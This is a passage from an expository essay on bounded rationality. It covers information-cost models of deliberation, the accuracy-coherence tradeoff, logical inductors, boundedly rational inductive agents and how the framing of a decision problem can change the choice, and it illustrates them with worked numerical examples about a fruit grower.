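The logarithmic cost follows from a model of search in which an agent draws options at random until it finds one in a target set of probability p. This takes 1/p draws on average. The cost should vary continuously with p and rise as p falls. It should also add up over stages, so that narrowing the options to a quarter has the same cost as halving them twice. Only a cost of the form −(1/α) ln p meets these conditions.

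In Ortega and colleagues' model, the penalty for searching grows much more slowly than the number of draws. Finding a one-in-a-million option takes a thousand times as many draws as finding a one-in-a-thousand option, but the penalty is only twice as large. The penalty is therefore a poor measure of time if every draw takes equally long. The model also rests on the strong assumption that a single number, α, can summarize all the limits on an agent's deliberation.

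To find the best P, consider moving a little probability from one option to another. At the maximum, no such move can raise F, so the quantity U(x) − (1/α) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) must be the same for every option. Call this common value v. Solving for P(x) gives

P(x) = Q(x) exp(α(U(x) − v)).

The probabilities must add up to 1, so v = (1/α) ln Z, where Z = Σ Q(x) exp(αU(x)), and therefore

P(x) = Q(x) exp(αU(x)) / Z.

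This is Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its utility. F averages a quantity that equals v for every option, so v is also the agent's net value.

Suppose an agent has two options with utilities 1 and 0, is initially equally likely to choose either, and α is 1. After deliberating, it chooses the better option with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. Its expected utility is also 0.73, and subtracting the information cost of 0.11 leaves a net value of 0.62. Without deliberating, it would get 0.50. If it deliberated enough to always choose the better option, its utility would be 1, but the information cost would be ln 2, about 0.69, leaving only 0.31. By this measure, the agent makes the best use of its resources when it chooses the worse option 27% of the time.

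| Precision α | Probability of the better option | Information cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the limit) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

For any finite set of options, the agent becomes an ordinary expected utility maximiser as the precision α grows. Let x* be an option with the highest utility. The sum Z is at least Q(x*) exp(αU(x*)) and at most exp(αU(x*)), so the net value lies between U(x*) + (1/α) ln Q(x*) and U(x*). If the agent had any chance of choosing x* at the start, the gap between these bounds shrinks to zero as α grows, and the odds of x* against any worse option grow without limit. When outcomes are uncertain, U(x) can stand for the expected utility of action x, so in the limit the agent picks an action with the highest expected utility.

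An agent can make Boltzmann choices without calculating any of these probabilities. It draws an option from Q, accepts it with probability exp(α(U(x) − U(x*))), and draws again if it rejects it. In the example with α = 1, it always accepts the better option and accepts the worse one 37% of the time. It needs about 1.5 draws on average and ends up with the better option 73% of the time, which matches the formula. This is a randomized version of Simon's satisficing. The number of draws depends on how common good options are and doesn't otherwise grow with the number of options. But the agent has to know the utility of the best option, or at least an upper limit on it.

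The result also depends on how we count the options. If we split the worse option into two identical ones and give all three equal initial probabilities, the agent chooses the better option only 58% of the time, down from 73%. To keep the 73%, we have to divide the worse option's initial probability between its two copies.

### Whether the best limited agent is coherent

A Boltzmann chooser has a utility function, but its choices can still look inconsistent. Suppose it makes each pairwise choice among three options with utilities 2, 1 and 0, with a precision of 1 and equal initial probabilities. Its choices form a cycle about 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an agent that chooses by coin toss. Cycles in an agent's choices therefore don't show that it has wasted its resources.

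Coherent beliefs also take a lot of computation. If the weather depends on 50 yes-or-no conditions, there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ combinations of them, and finding the exact probability of hail given some new evidence can require adding up the probabilities of a large share of these. Much less computation is needed if the conditions are connected in a simple way. But no fast method works for every case, assuming P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing even a good approximation is intractable. Thorstad cites their work as an example of inferences that may be beyond our abilities, and argues that rationality can't require us to do what we are unable to do.

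An agent can easily be coherent if it doesn't mind being wrong, like a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by 150%. Thorstad (2021) argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that limited agents face a systematic choice between ways of organising their thinking that promote coherence and ways that promote accuracy.

For example, suppose it hails in 30% of weeks like this one and the rest are dry. The grower uses the clouds to estimate the chance of hail at 0.35 and her barometer to estimate the chance of a dry week at 0.75. These add up to 1.10, so a bookmaker could take €0.10 from her by selling her a bet on each that pays €1. A neighbour who gives 0.5 to each is coherent and safe from the bookmaker, but his estimates are each wrong by 0.2, while hers are each wrong by 0.05.

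Subtracting 0.05 from both figures would make her coherent and more accurate. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti generalises this: for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a smaller squared error however things turn out. Some philosophers regard this as a strong argument for coherence, but the theorem doesn't account for the work of finding the better set. With two beliefs it takes a moment, but with Cherniak's 140, even checking for contradictions is infeasible. A limited agent may gain more accuracy by spending its time on the barometer.

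Andrews and Sarkar found that more coherent language models also forecast more accurately. This is compatible with Thorstad's trade-off, which concerns how one agent should use the resources it has. Andrews and Sarkar compared different models, and a better-trained model could easily be both more coherent and more accurate.

The exploitation arguments change in a similar way. Suppose an agent could check each decision for money pumps at a cost of $0.02, and that without the check it would meet a dealer like the academic's dean once in 10,000 decisions and lose $60. The average loss is $0.006 per decision, so the best program doesn't check. If dealers learn which agents are easy to exploit and come back, the losses will grow and checking may become worthwhile. A bounded-optimal agent therefore avoids the kinds of exploitation it meets often enough to justify the cost of checking, and which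 kinds those are depends on its environment as well as its abilities.

The designer's ranking of programs satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, since she ranks them by the expected value V. So she can be coherent in choosing a program whose own choices and beliefs are incoherent. An argument from coherence to the behaviour of advanced AI systems would have to show that coherence is worth the computation it requires of the systems themselves.

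It is less clear whether we should call the resulting choices rational. In Thorstad's example, someone books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. She passes over an excellent $100 room six miles away and books a barely acceptable one near her price limit. Simon would call her behaviour procedurally rational because it resulted from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad objects that a good procedure can lead to a bad choice, so we should assess the two separately. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad (2023) takes the same view of beliefs. He allows that an incoherent belief may be irrational, but thinks it is misleading to say only this if the person would have had to waste effort to avoid it.

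### Explaining people's shortcuts

In resource-rational analysis, psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use these ideas to explain human behaviour. They specify a task, the available mental operations, and the time and effort each one takes. They then work out the best strategy under those limits and compare it with what people do. In *Inquiry under bounds*, Thorstad objects that the coherent model instead requires the same thing of "toddlers, teenagers, thirty-somethings and toads", although their minds work quite differently.

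Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that people may be right to base many decisions on very few mental samples, as a simple calculation illustrates. Suppose you have to guess which of two outcomes will occur. You can't calculate the probability p of the first, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but you can imagine an outcome, and you will imagine the first with probability p. If you guess the first outcome you imagine, you will be right two times in three on average. Imagining three outcomes and following the majority raises this to 70%, and even if you knew p exactly, you would be right only 75% of the time. If imagining each outcome takes one second and acting on your guess takes another, one sample gives you 0.33 correct guesses per second and three samples give you 0.18. Three samples are better only if acting takes more than 39 seconds. Someone who guesses from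 one sample will often choose the less likely outcome, which a coherent agent who knew p would never do.

A test question by the psychologist Shane Frederick provides some evidence from people. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people are tempted to answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. Thorstad adopts the explanation that they save effort by treating "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00". He argues that accepting some mistakes like this is sensible, because checking every quick answer would also take effort. If a shortcut fails once in 50 uses, a failure wastes ten minutes, and a check takes 30 seconds, then not checking loses an average of 12 seconds per use, so checking isn't worthwhile.

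Thorstad also cites Frederick's finding that people tend not to make the mistake when the numbers are different. This suggests that they usually notice when a shortcut is unreliable and that the original question is unusually misleading. The finding fits the theory, but it doesn't measure how much time and effort checking takes or show that people check as often as they should.

Critics can reasonably worry that such explanations would fit any behaviour. Ortega and colleagues concede in a footnote that for any policy, one can construct an objective that it optimises, as Shah did for the twitching robot. A psychologist who may choose the costs, the available operations and the environment after seeing the data has a great deal of freedom to fit them. Thorstad holds that we should judge a mental shortcut by how it performs in the environments where people are supposed to use it, so failures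 in a laboratory don't refute it. This is fair, but it protects the theory from almost any evidence unless its defenders specify those environments in advance.

Boltzmann choice illustrates the difficulty. Suppose someone chooses the better of two options 73% of the time. This fits a precision of 1 and a utility difference of 1, but it fits a precision of 2 and a difference of 0.5 equally well. It also fits someone who chooses that option 73% of the time out of habit, without deliberating. To tell these explanations apart, we need to change the task while keeping the estimates fixed. If we double the utility difference, a Boltzmann chooser with the same precision should choose the better option 88% of the time, while the person acting from habit should stay at 73%.

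## Rational belief and choice without logical omniscience

Suppose the bookmaker offers the fruit grower a ticket that pays €1 if the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. She has only pencil and paper and can't work out the digit in time. There are ten possible digits and she has no reason to favour any of them, so €0.10 seems a fair price. But the rules of probability require a price of €1 if the digit is a 7 and €0 if it isn't, so €0.10 is wrong in either case.

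Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain why in *Logical Induction* (2016). If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The grower must then be as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same reasoning requires a probability of 0. She can't assign 0.1 in either case, and, as Savage saw, she can find out which probability is right only by computing the digit.

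She could work out the digit by thinking alone, but not whether it will hail. Once she has seen the sky, conditionalisation determines how her beliefs should change. Standard theory has no such rule for someone who is still partway through working out the digit.

### What the bookmaker has to know

A bookmaker who has computed the digit can exploit her price. If it is a 7, he buys the ticket from her for €0.10 and collects €1. If it isn't, he sells her the ticket for €0.10 and pays nothing. Her loss is certain in both cases, because the digit could not have been anything else. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't to exploit her this way. An agent that is safe from every Dutch book must therefore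 be logically omniscient.

Exploiting the grower here is much harder than in the earlier case, where she gave hail and no hail a probability of 0.6 each. Anyone who could add the two numbers could profit from that mistake. The bookmaker can profit from her ignorance of π only by doing the computation that she couldn't do. It therefore seems reasonable to ask only that an agent be safe from bookmakers with limited computing power.

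Ian Hacking was among the first to look for a weaker standard of this kind. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, a reprint of a 1967 paper) responds to Savage's problem about π. One approach, which Garrabrant and colleagues trace to this paper, is to apply the rule about implication only after someone has proved that A implies B. This removes the demand for certainty, but it gives the grower no guidance on what to believe before she computes the digit. She could give a claim about its value a probability of 0.1 or 0.9.

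### Prices, traders and exploitation

Logical induction, the theory in the 2016 paper, answers this question by treating probabilities as prices. A reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these prices every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner must be willing to buy or sell any number of shares at its current prices.

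Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs. For example, by day n, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to set good prices for sentences long before their proofs or disproofs appear.

A trader is a program that takes the day number and price history and determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It must compute its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at an exact price.

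To judge how a trader is doing on day n, we consider every way of assigning true and false to the sentences that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. The trader's holdings have a value under each of these assignments. Write Tᵢ for its trades on day i, including the cash it spent or received, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the value of everything it holds under assignment W. The trader exploits the reasoner if the set

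{W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with the theorems published by day n}

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader can gain without bound while risking only a bounded amount.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. After that, each share it buys for $0.50 is certainly worth $1, so the trader's profits grow forever and it exploits the reasoner.

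A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or disprove. Suppose arithmetic proves that at least one of two sentences is true but doesn't prove or disprove either one. If their prices are $0.20 and $0.30, ten shares of each cost $5 in total, and once the proof appears, the shares are worth at least $10 under every assignment of truth values consistent with it.

A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such a reasoner a logical inductor. They prove that for any computable process that publishes theorems, a computable logical inductor exists. The proof has four steps:

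1. For any single trader, there are prices at which it can make almost no money. If it buys at one price and sells at another, continuity guarantees a price in between at which it does neither.
2. A program lists all the polynomial-time traders and gives each one a budget, scaling down any trade that could lose more than the budget allows.
3. It combines these traders into one firm, adding another to the mixture each day and giving the later ones less weight. If any trader could exploit the reasoner, the firm could too.
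4. Each day, the reasoner sets prices at which the firm makes at most a tiny amount, and these amounts add up to a finite total. The firm therefore can't exploit the reasoner, so no trader can.

### What a logical inductor learns

The proofs of the main theorems about logical inductors all show that a trader could exploit the prices if they lacked some desirable property.

The simplest theorem is that the price of every sentence converges. Suppose a price kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was low and sell it whenever the price was high. It would make at least $0.20 each time without risking more than $0.40, so its gains would have no limit. (The actual proof uses a trader that buys and sells fractions of a share, to satisfy the continuity rule.) A similar argument shows that the limiting prices satisfy the rules of probability,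 with a price of $1 for every theorem and $0 for every contradiction.

A reasoner could achieve this result just by pricing everything at 0 and changing a price to 1 whenever a proof appeared, but logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs at once. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write for each number n, but proving it requires running the program, which might take until day 2ⁿ. The price of the nth sentence on day n provably approaches 1 as n grows. If it fell below $0.95 again and again, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and make at least $0.05 per share. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

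A third theorem supports the grower's price of €0.10. It applies to a series of claims that each say a particular digit of π is a 7, where the digits are too far along for the reasoner to compute in time. If one in ten of the claims is true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subseries with a different proportion of true claims, then the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 0.1. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are this unpredictable, but if they are, someone who can't compute a digit should treat it much like a spin of a ten-sided top.

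Garrabrant and colleagues regard the variety of these results as evidence for the criterion. They collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner without logical omniscience. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them: a program can compute it, and nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice. They then proved that ten others follow.

No algorithm could have all 17. For example, the philosopher Haim Gaifman wanted a reasoner to become certain of a general claim after seeing enough instances of it. No computable reasoner can do this and also have beliefs that are coherent in the limit. In the example of the slow program, the inductor becomes nearly certain about each input, but its probability that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input stays below 1 forever, because nobody can prove the general claim.

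### No deadline

The guarantees of logical induction apply in the long run, which can be extremely long. Its inventors call the algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical, and say that it doesn't use its resources efficiently. It also doesn't select which questions to work on. A grower with one hour to decide whether to pick her crop needs to spend that hour on the question of hail, but the algorithm updates its prices regardless of which ones matter to her.

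Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, how long its price takes to become reliable. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any level of confidence, a day after which the sentence's price must stay above that level if the sentence is a theorem. We could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by searching at the same time for a proof and for a price that is too low after the computed day. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem stays below some level short of 1. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can tell, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem.

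The criterion also doesn't limit the prices on any particular day. We could replace an inductor's prices for the first million days with random numbers, and it would still be a logical inductor. An agent that has to make one important decision tomorrow therefore can't rely on the criterion.

### From prices to choices

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose anything. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) argue in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that building an agent to pick the option with the highest expected utility under these probabilities fails, because it is hard to say what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. An agent that never takes an option gets no evidence about the reward it would have received, so a mistaken low estimate can last forever.

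Oesterheld and colleagues therefore define rational choice directly. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In round t it sees a finite set of options, picks one, states an estimate eₜ of the reward it will get, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. It tries to do well in the current round and ignores how its choice affects later ones. The theory doesn't define a reward for the options the agent didn't take.

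The agent also has a set of hypotheses about how to choose. In each round, a hypothesis h recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ. The set might contain every hypothesis that a program can compute within some time limit. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- No overestimation: the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds is at most zero in the limit. For any positive number ε, however small, this average eventually stays below ε.
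- Coverage: the agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if hₜ > eₜ, that is, if the hypothesis promises more than the agent expects to get. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have tested it by following its recommendation in some set of rounds M. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the rounds in M so far, must fall without limit as the rejections continue.

Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. An agent that always expects 0 never overestimates, and one that always expects 1 never rejects a hypothesis. Together the conditions are much more demanding. If a hypothesis always delivers the reward it promises, its record never falls, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent must expect at least as much as the hypothesis promises, and because it can't overestimate, it must earn at least that much on average.

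### Six decisions

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so those that have lost their wealth can eventually bid again.

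Suppose the agent chooses in every round between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. There are two hypotheses. The safe hypothesis recommends the guaranteed reward and promises 0.6, and the betting hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 1. Each gets an allowance of 1/t at the start of round t. The digits are 0 in rounds 1, 4 and 6, and 1 in round 3.

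| Round | Wealth of betting hypothesis | Its bid | Bid of safe hypothesis | Agent's choice | Estimate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | bet | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | certain option | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.60 | bet | 0.83 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.60 | bet | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | certain option | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | bet | 0.62 | 0 |

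After six rounds, the agent has tested the betting hypothesis four times. The hypothesis predicted a total reward of 4, but the agent received 1, so the hypothesis's record is −3. The hypothesis has lost all its wealth, and its allowances won't add up to more than 0.6 until round 12. If it loses then, it has to wait until round 23. The agent keeps testing the hypothesis, but less and less often, and takes the certain 0.6 in nearly all the other rounds. If every digit had been 1, the hypothesis would have got back at least what it paid each time, and the agent would have gone on betting.

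The agent overestimates badly at first, but it can't keep doing so. The safe hypothesis always earns exactly what it bids, so all the overestimation comes from the betting hypothesis, which can't lose more than its total allowance. That allowance is about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds, so the agent's average overestimate is at most 0.0075 per round.

With infinitely many hypotheses, the total allowance in each round must be finite, and its average over the rounds must fall to zero. But each hypothesis must receive an unlimited amount in the long run, so that it can always be tested again. For example, the ith hypothesis could receive 1/(t × i²) in each round t after round i. If every hypothesis takes at most time g(t) in round t, up to a constant factor, the agent needs only slightly more time than g(t).

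Except in trivial cases, the agent needs a longer time limit than its hypotheses. If the limits were the same, a hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent was not going to take, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it, which violates coverage.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how an agent can go wrong if it does without promises and follows whichever hypothesis has the highest average reward per test. Suppose the agent chooses from a list of numbers and receives the number it picks. One policy always picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent happens to test the first policy, which is better, mainly on lists with no number above 0.5, that policy will look worse. Promises solve this problem because the agent compares each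 reward with what the hypothesis promised for that list.

### What the agent can count on

Two theorems describe how well a BRIA does if its hypotheses include everything that a program can compute within the time limit. In the first, a program within that time limit can identify an option in every round t that guarantees a reward of at least Lₜ. The agent's average reward is then at least the average of Lₜ in the long run. A dealer therefore can't keep taking money from the agent at a steady rate if the agent can find an option to decline the deal.

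The other theorem is about bets like the one on π. If an option's rewards are so irregular that the agent can't pick out rounds in which they differ on average from some mean, the agent will earn at least that mean in the long run. Suppose the agent can either bet on a binary digit of π or take a guaranteed amount that changes from round to round. If it can't predict the digits, it learns to bet when the guaranteed amount is below 0.5 and to take that amount when it is above 0.5.

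### When the environment predicts the agent

Logical omniscience can be impossible as well as computationally demanding. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a program that chooses between two options. The safe option pays 0.5. The other option pays 1 if the program chooses the safe option in this same decision, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the program is deterministic, knows every logical truth and always picks the option it knows to be better. Its choice is a fact about a computation, so it knows what it will choose. If it knows it will take the safe option, it knows the other option pays 1 and takes that instead. If it knows it will take the other option, it knows it will get nothing and takes the safe one instead. In both cases it does the opposite of what it knew it would do, so no such program can exist.

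A BRIA that receives this offer in every round learns to take the safe option. One hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises 0.5, which the option always yields. The agent must therefore expect at least 0.5 in all but finitely many rounds and earn at least that much on average. The other option yields nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the share of rounds in which the agent takes it must tend to zero. With the allowances from the previous example and a rival hypothesis that promises 1 for the other option, the agent would try that option at most 28 times in a million rounds.

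The contradiction disappears because the agent never has to know what the rejected option would have paid. It judges the rival hypothesis only by the reward it gets when it follows that hypothesis's recommendation, and that reward is always zero. The drawback of this approach is that the theory covers only behavior over a long series of similar offers, while the original contradiction arises in a single decision.

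Logical inductors avoid a similar paradox. Consider the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence is below $0.80". If the price is below $0.80, the sentence is true and traders should buy it; otherwise it is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such sentences approach $0.80 as n grows. The prices get so close that traders, whose orders must vary continuously with the price, can't tell whether they are above or below $0.80.

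A trader that could compute the exact price would not have this problem. It could determine whether each sentence was true and make at least $0.20 on it. Therefore, no logical inductor can run in polynomial time, because a polynomial-time trader could then run the same program and exploit it.

Philosophers have studied predictions of this kind since the 1960s, mostly through Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that contains a small prize. A reliable predictor has already put a large prize in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. A BRIA learns to take only the closed box, because it then receives the large prize promised by the hypothesis that recommends this choice. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, because the contents of the closed box are fixed before you choose, so taking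 both boxes always adds the small prize.

Many computer scientists would judge the agent by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best option would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues object to this standard with a variant of Newcomb's problem. If an agent chooses option A with probability p, then A pays 0.25 + 0.5p and B pays 0.25p more than A. An agent that always chooses A gets 0.75, but its regret is 0.25 because B would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses B gets 0.25 and has no regret. Minimising regret here means choosing the policy that earns least. Someone who thinks the prediction shouldn't affect the choice could still defend B, but would have to accept earning less.

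### Two such agents in a game

In a game between two rational agents, each is part of the other's environment and tries to predict the other. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two players with common knowledge of rationality will both defect.

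Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a game-theoretic result showing that a wide range of outcomes is possible. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed choice, which in this game is 0.25, from defecting. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are two BRIAs whose play converges to a pattern as close to it as we like. Two BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate nearly all the time, even though each considers only its reward in the current round. Conversely, any BRIA with a rich enough set of hypotheses gets at least its maximin payoff on average.

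An agent like this can keep rejecting the hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1, because that hypothesis earns less than it promises whenever the agent tests it. In the proof, both agents always expect 0.5 and usually cooperate. In a small share of rounds that they select together, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other defects, which is the worst choice for the tester. The hypothesis that recommends defecting then earns 0.25 instead of 1. Its record falls by 0.75 with every test, so the agent satisfies coverage.

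This construction shows that cooperation is possible, but gives little reason to expect it. The agents need a shared way of selecting the test rounds, and each has to respond to the other's tests in exactly the right way. The definition also lets an agent decide which rounds count as tests, and here the test rounds are exactly those in which the hypothesis is bound to fail. The theorem also covers much worse outcomes. If both agents defect in 99% of rounds and cooperate in the rest, each gets 0.255, just above the maximin payoff. Some other learning methods, including those that minimise regret, always end in defection in this game.

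### Compared with classical coherence

Both theories keep the idea behind the Dutch book argument, that a rational agent shouldn't be exploitable, but weaken it in different ways.

| | Coherent agent | Logical inductor | BRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent beliefs | always | in the limit | not required |
| Safe from | every bookmaker | polynomial-time traders with limited risk | steady losses when it can find a guaranteed option |
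| Total it may lose | nothing | a limited amount to each trader | no limit, but the average loss per round falls to zero |
| Guarantee on a given day | full | none | none |

Logical inductors and BRIAs differ in how much they can lose in total. A single polynomial-time trader can take only a limited amount from a logical inductor, although that amount may be impossible to know in advance. A BRIA has to keep testing hypotheses that promise more than it expects, and someone who profits from those tests can do so forever. In the example with the safe option and the prediction, the agent gives up 0.5 every time it tries the other option, and it never stops trying it altogether.

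A BRIA's estimates for different decisions also don't have to fit together as coherent probabilities do. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether they could strengthen the definition to imply the kind of coherence logical inductors have.

Bounded optimality, by contrast, is defined for a particular machine, and every mistake counts, including early ones. Two BRIAs would rank very differently if one took a thousand rounds to learn and the other a billion. But designers can seldom find a bounded-optimal program, whereas the auction gives a general method for building a BRIA. Oesterheld and colleagues add that the environment may also predict a designer who compares programs, so moving the decision from the agent to the designer doesn't always remove the paradox.

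Both kinds of agent are protected only from opponents or hypotheses that use less computation than they do. A logical inductor that is safe from all polynomial-time traders can't itself run in polynomial time, and a BRIA can't cover every hypothesis that runs within its own time limit. This limit bears on Omohundro's argument that a self-improving machine would look for all its weaknesses and remove them. Given enough time, a machine could in principle learn to resist every scheme that a much weaker opponent could compute, but these results don't guarantee that it could resist a rival that computes as much as it does.

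## Rational choice relative to a description of the problem

A logical inductor starts with a formal language for stating questions, and a BRIA sees a finite set of options in each round. Real problems seldom come in this form. The fruit grower divided the coming week into "dry" and "hail", but she could also have distinguished windy weeks from calm ones, or asked whether her buyer will still be in business next Friday. The axioms don't determine which of these distinctions she should make.

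### Small worlds

Savage wanted a state to describe the world without omitting anything relevant. Nobody can list everything that might turn out to be relevant, so he insisted that his theory was valid only in small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts how he explained the idea with two proverbs. In a small world, you can always look before you leap, because you can feasibly work out in advance how you would respond to anything that might happen, but in a large world you have to cross some bridges when you come to them. The paper argues that a general account of rational decisions has to go beyond Savage's theory.

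Naudé (2023) applies this limit to machines in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*. He argues that expected utility theory restricts AI systems to small worlds, where worries about whether they share human values become somewhat less urgent and can be treated as ordinary safety problems. This argument fits a program that plays Go, because the rules of the game define all the states. It is less convincing for language models that do open-ended work, because their developers never list the possible states.

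### When a finer description changes the choice

With two states, the grower valued waiting at 70 and picking early at 60. Suppose she now remembers that strong wind knocks fruit off the trees, and splits the dry weeks into those with strong wind and those without.

| State | Probability | Pick early | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and calm | 0.5 | 60 | 100 |
| Dry and windy | 0.2 | 60 | 40 |
| Hail | 0.3 | 60 | 0 |

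Waiting is now worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 58, so she should pick early. Her probability of a dry week is still 0.7, and her preferences satisfy the axioms under both descriptions.

The two calculations disagree because the first one valued every dry week as if it were calm. For a coarse description to give every act the same expected utility as its refinement, it is enough that the probability of each coarse state S is the sum of the probabilities of the finer states s within it, and that for every act f

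u(f, S) = Σ P(s | S) u(f, s).

The value of an act in a coarse state must be its average value over the finer states, weighted by how likely each one is given the coarse state. For waiting in a dry week, that average is 58/0.7, or about 83. If the grower had written 83 instead of 100 in her original table, she would have valued waiting at 58.

The two descriptions can lead to the same choice even when the condition fails, if the errors are small. The coarse table overvalued waiting by 12, which changed the choice because waiting was ahead by only 10.

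The grower can't easily check whether her small world meets the condition, because the check requires the finer description she was trying to do without. A finer description may also leave something out. Suppose that in half of the windy weeks, other growers lose so much fruit that prices double, which makes her remaining crop worth 80 instead of 40. Picking early still earns her 60, because she sells at once. Waiting is now worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 62, so she should wait after all. She would therefore have chosen correctly with her original description, wrongly after adding some detail, and correctly again after adding more.

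### Programs as objects of choice

People usually describe their options as actions, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", rather than as functions from states to outcomes. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) therefore build a theory in which the agent chooses among simple programs. A primitive test is a yes-or-no question about the world, and the agent can combine tests with "and" and "not". A program is either a primitive action or an instruction of the form "if t then a, else b", where t is a test and a and b are programs. The grower might consider "if the barometer is falling then pick, else wait".

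The agent also has a theory, a set of tests that it takes to be true whatever happens. With n primitive tests there are 2ⁿ complete sets of answers, and the theory rules some of them out. Each program determines one action for every remaining set of answers.

The main axiom is called cancellation. Take two lists of programs, and suppose that for every set of answers the theory allows, the two lists lead to the same actions the same number of times, though perhaps in a different order. If the agent likes each program on the first list at least as much as its counterpart on the second, for every pair except the last, then in the last pair it must like the program on the second list at least as much as the one on the first. The grower's lists might look like this:

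| Pair | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | if falling then pick, else prune | if falling then wait, else prune |
| 2 | if falling then wait, else spray | if falling then pick, else spray |

If the barometer is falling, each list contains one "pick" and one "wait". Otherwise each contains one "prune" and one "spray". What the grower would do with a steady barometer can't affect how she ranks picking and waiting with a falling one, so if she weakly prefers picking in the first pair, she must also weakly prefer it in the second.

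Any expected utility maximiser satisfies cancellation, because the programs on the two lists have the same total expected utility. If the first list's program has at least as much expected utility as the second's in every pair but one, the second list's program must have at least as much in the remaining pair. Blume and colleagues prove the converse for finite sets of programs. If the agent's preferences are complete and satisfy cancellation, there are states, outcomes, a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome such that the agent prefers one program to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The states can be the sets of answers that the agent's theory allows.

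Preferences with gaps require a slightly stronger version of cancellation and a set of probabilities or utilities, as in the committee that Nau's theorem describes. A state must then specify the answers to the tests and one way of filling the gaps.

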